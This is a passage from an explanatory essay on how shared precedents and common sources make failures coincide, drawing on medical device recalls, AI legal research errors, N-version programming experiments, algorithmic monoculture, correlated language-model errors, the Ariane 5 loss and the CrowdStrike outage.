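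Another approach uses the links between devices to predict recalls. Semenov, in *Researchers Use AI to Better Predict Medical Device Recalls*, describes DeepPredicate, a model built by a team that includes several of Everhart's co-authors. In tests on data from 45,398 devices cleared between 2003 and 2020, the share of actual recalls it caught was 6.56 percentage points higher than for traditional models. A prototype tool based on it is available for research only.

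An association can be useful for prediction whatever its cause. If a careless manufacturer tends to cite its own pumps as predicates, those links will help predict recalls even if no design flaw passes from one pump to the next. But an inspector who wants to prevent a recall has to know the cause, because changing the predicate won't correct careless manufacturing.

### Overruled cases and retracted papers

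Courts and scientific journals withdraw precedents more openly than device makers do. When a higher court overrules a decision, the big American legal databases put a warning flag on it. Since 2018, Westlaw has also flagged some decisions that rely on an overruled one.

A language model that answers from retrieved cases may still present the old rule. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study of commercial legal research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, reports that Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the standard for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. One answer doesn't show how common the mistake is, and the tools have changed since. But a tool can give a wrong answer even when its database marks the case as overruled. *Casey* matched the question very closely, and decades of later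 decisions repeat its test, so a search could return the overruled rule even if it left out *Casey* itself.

A retraction notice may never reach the model. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a similar problem. The researchers also asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, and about two thirds of its answers were positive. GPT-4o-mini answered from its training alone, but a current model that searches the web has a better chance of finding the notice.

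Neither law nor scientific publishing fully corrects the later work that relied on a withdrawn source. Flagging a case as overruled usually leaves earlier final judgments in place, so the people who lost under the old rule don't automatically get a new hearing. A retraction notice appears on the retracted paper, but not on the review articles that included its results. A model that retrieves one of those reviews can repeat the withdrawn finding without retrieving the paper or the notice.

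### What it would take to trace descendants

Tracing a precedent's descendants starts with a record of which precedents each new case used. For medical devices, the public summary is supposed to name the predicate, but *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024) notes that the FDA's public data sets don't link predicates directly to the devices that cite them. Everhart and colleagues had to use a program to extract the links from documents, and Kadakia and colleagues used a regulatory intelligence platform to find descendants.

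Small gaps in the record grow along a chain, because one missing link hides everything beyond it. Kadakia and colleagues found predicates for 127 of 156 devices, or 81%, while Almarie and colleagues found them for 97.5%. If links go missing at random and each device has a single predicate, the chance of tracing a descendant is the share of known links multiplied by itself once for each generation:

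| Share of links on record | One generation | Three generations | Five generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 81% | 54% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 97.5% | 93% | 88% |

A retrieval system could do better than this with almost no extra work, since it can log every case it returns. The log would record which cases a clerk saw, but not which ones she used. Suppose the search returned the keyboard case for 150 of 1,000 requests, and the case changed ten decisions. The shop would have to recheck 150 requests to find those ten, which is tedious but much better than rechecking all 1,000. Asking clerks to mark the precedent they relied on would shorten the list, but some would forget, and others wouldn't know what had influenced them.

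The shop also needs to record why it withdrew the case, because the reason determines whether it must check the descendants. If the clerk typed the wrong amount, the mistake probably affected one customer. If she granted the claim without opening the courier's log, anyone who followed her reasoning may have done the same. This is the FDA's distinction between manufacturing and design faults. A descendant whose clerk did open the log is sound, and the shop needn't check the cases that relied on it for the original mistake.

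Someone then has to receive the warning and have the power to act on it. A hospital can stop using a pump more easily than it can replace a patient's artificial hip. The refund shop probably won't ask customers for their money back, so its main reason to trace old refunds is to keep them from guiding new ones. It could mark each faulty record as withdrawn and leave it out of ordinary searches, but keep it for anyone who needs to trace its descendants.

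If no links exist, the shop could search with the withdrawn case as the query to find later cases that resemble it. Programmers can look for copies of a function that lacks a security check in the same way. The search would miss descendants that no longer look like the original and return some cases that only happen to be similar. A clerk would still have to open the courier's log for each result.

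## Why shared precedents make failures coincide

Cases that follow the same faulty precedent tend to go wrong in the same way, and reviewers who have all read it tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers at the refund desk each miss 10% of faulty decisions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same faulty decision 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from one precedent that misleads all three. They then all miss the same 2% of faults. Each independently misses about 8% of the remaining faults, so all three miss only another 0.05%. Together they let through about 2.05% of faults, some 20 times as many as before, although each reviewer's own miss rate is unchanged.

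Adding reviewers can't bring the figure below 2% if they all read the same precedent. If each reviewer took enough care to halve the misses that are purely her own, the figure would fall only from 2.05% to 2.01%. But withholding the precedent from one of the three would cut it to about 0.2%. Similarly, in the weighting model, the average across ten clerks still contained the error of a precedent they had all read.

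### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

People can also make the same mistakes without sharing a precedent. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

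Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

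The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

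Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, so copying from a classmate can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, so people working separately can still make the same mistakes. The students could use any reference books they liked, but the experiment didn't vary those sources, so it can't show how much a shared source would increase the overlap in mistakes.

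Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called it a small classroom exercise with too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed out that in a UCLA study of six programs, there was only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

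Knight and Leveson answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The objections are quoted from the same paper, so this is one side's account. They noted that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so a count of identical faults is weak evidence of whether programs fail independently. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, run by a team that included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

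Voting is still useful, even though the point about counting faults is right. In the 1986 experiment, majority votes by three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the votes would have failed on about 0.0001%. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

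Such an error matters most where the required failure rate is too low to test directly. American regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail at most once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent at such low rates.

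Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. Agents from several companies, working in three languages, wrote 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests. Twenty-seven of these never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

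The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents wrote programs that measured the circle passing through all three points. These programs gave the wrong answer when the points formed a long, flat triangle, which fits inside a smaller circle.

Voting by three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. That program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average would have been 173 before any vote.

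### When a better tool makes a group worse off

Sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of a group's decisions even if nothing unusual goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates privately or buy a ranking from a common supplier. The common ranking is more accurate, but every firm that buys it gets the same ranking, with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

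In a simplified example with invented numbers, one candidate is outstanding and the others are all alike. Each firm's own reader spots the outstanding candidate 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's reader. The shared tool spots her 80% of the time, but when it misses her, both firms miss her.

If each firm uses its own reader, the firms miss her only when both readers do, so one of them hires her 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of the time. Each firm gets her half of those times, or 42% overall. If both firms use the tool, one of them hires her 80% of the time, so each gets her 40% of the time.

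Yet each firm has a reason to switch. If only one firm uses the tool, it hires her 80% of the time when it chooses first. When it chooses second, it can hire her only if the other firm has missed her, so its chance is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. On average, it hires her 56% of the time.

| A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Other firm uses its own reader | Other firm uses the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
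| Uses its own reader | 42% | 36% |
| Uses the tool | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and end up with 40% instead of 42%. The outstanding candidate is also more likely to go without a job.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general version under two conditions. A firm choosing second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its rival's, and it must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always a tool that is more accurate than the private rankings and that both firms will adopt, but that leaves them with worse hires overall. Some standard models of ranking errors meet the conditions, but in at least one, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

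The losses in their examples are small. In one, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires, and in another, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The problem can also be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In the simplified case, it arises only if the tool spots the candidate between 75% and 84% of the time. If the tool were less accurate, the firms would not both choose to use it, and if it were more accurate, both would be better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

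In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each picked a model at random to do the ranking, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently at random. Some of that 20% were probably poor fits for the job.

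In a version where each firm could hire only one person, firms did best with the newest models. The mistakes of these models were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found jobs did best when every firm used the same model, because an applicant all the firms liked could choose among them.

These models and simulations are about tools that rank new candidates, not tools that retrieve past cases. The same reasoning applies to retrieval if several firms compete for the same opportunities and the same retrieved case leads them all to overlook one of them. It doesn't apply to a refund desk, because one clerk's right answer doesn't help another clerk's customer.

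### How similar language models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues also compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

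Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern among accurate models, since two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Whatever its cause, this similarity limits how much a vote among models can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

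Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models together are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

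Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the 51 may be reasonable readings that the models share.

Forecasts seem to show even stronger dependence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But if these were yes-or-no questions, this measure can overstate dependence, because two forecasters who always say about 50% will be wrong in the same direction every time, even if they have never influenced one another.

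*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the benefit of voting among programs with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Twelve older models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the gain expected under independence, and less than 30% when one model had written all of them. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

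An obvious remedy is to have a model from another company do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can achieve. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

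The first term is the share of false claims both checkers would accept if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% and keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who found 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, this share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Choosing a more accurate checker is therefore likely to help more than choosing one from a different company.

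None of these experiments gave the models past cases to work from, so they show how much errors coincide without retrieval. If two models from different companies search the same case base, a faulty case could mislead both. The formula would then understate the risk unless someone had measured ρ with that case in the case base.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after launch, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

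Two identical units measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active, and the main computer could switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. Both ran the same software, which was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the ground. On Ariane 4, this part kept running during the first part of the flight so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

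During the flight, this function converted a number related to horizontal speed into an integer. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected only four, because they wanted to limit the load on the processor and believed that the other three, including this one, would stay within safe limits. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight data.

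The unit shut down after the error, as its specification required. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where shutting down makes sense because a healthy backup can take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same flight, and it stopped at almost the same moment. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side.

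If each unit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random hardware fault on a given flight, both would fail together once in a million flights. That calculation doesn't apply to a software fault that the flight path triggers, because the two units are identical and the same fault would stop both.

A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one, partly because the unit's specification didn't include the new rocket's flight path. Engineers replaced the real units with software models in the full flight simulations. The Board warned against assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the real units.

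No AI system retrieved the old code, but the accident shows how a sound solution can become a fault in a new setting when nobody records the limits within which it works. It also shows that a backup doesn't protect against a mistake if it contains the same one.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

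CrowdStrike's analysis found that one type of detection rule in Falcon could refer to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program didn't need to read it. The new rule required a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of the list. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

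CrowdStrike's tool for checking updates was also built to expect 21 inputs, so it let the file through. A reviewer who has read the same misleading precedent as the writer can miss an error for the same reason.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many affected machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Staff often had to restart them by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, and later introduced staged releases. If the update had first gone to 1% of the machines that crashed, the company could have stopped it after about 85,000 failures.

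This outage shows the danger of a common dependence, because otherwise unrelated organisations lost their computers on the same morning. It didn't involve AI retrieval either, and nobody had copied an old solution into a new setting.

### When variety is worth its cost

Sharing a precedent doesn't in itself raise the average number of failures. Suppose each of ten shops relies on one past case, and any case has a 5% chance of being faulty. The average number of shops that fail is 0.5, whether they all use the same case or ten different ones. With ten different cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one shop fails and almost no chance that all ten do. With a shared case, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail and a 95% chance that none does.

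Sharing can also make the fault less likely, because the shops can pool their checking. Suppose 10% of cases are faulty before checking, and ten hours of checking halves that to 5%. If all ten shops spent their ten hours on one shared case, ten halvings would reduce the risk to about 0.01%. In practice, later hours of checking catch less, but even three halvings would reduce it to 1.25%. If one shop finds a fault, correcting it once can fix it for all ten.

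Neither advantage is guaranteed. Ten users may each assume that the others have checked, and the long use of Ariane 4's software made engineers less inclined to test it. A correction has to arrive before the damage is done, and it reaches everyone only if somebody knows where the copies are. Often nobody knows this for medical devices descended from recalled ones.

Variety is worth having mainly when one party's success can make up for another's failure, as with a backup, a second opinion or a vote. It can also be worth having if ten failures at once do more harm than ten spread over a year. For example, a hospital whose computers fail can send patients to its neighbour, unless the neighbour's computers have failed too. Where neither condition holds, uniformity may be harmless or even useful, as with the increasingly similar variable names in Kaggle programs.

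The alternatives also have to differ in whatever causes the error. The 27 students differed in education and experience but found the same parts of the problem hard. Two clerks who use different search programs gain little if both programs return the keyboard case, and opening the courier's log would be a better check.

An independent second check can be valuable even if it is rather poor. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of faults. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two together miss 5.5% of faults. If the second reviewer instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, the two together miss only 3%, even though this second reviewer would be the worse choice to work alone.

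Finally, something useful has to happen when the two decisions disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compared the results of two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they differed. A train can wait while someone finds out which program is right, and so can a refund request, but a rocket in flight can't. The shop could have a second clerk decide without seeing any precedents and send disagreements to a supervisor. That doubles the clerks' work and gives the supervisor some false alarms, so it makes more sense for a £2,000 claim than for a claim on a pair of headphones.
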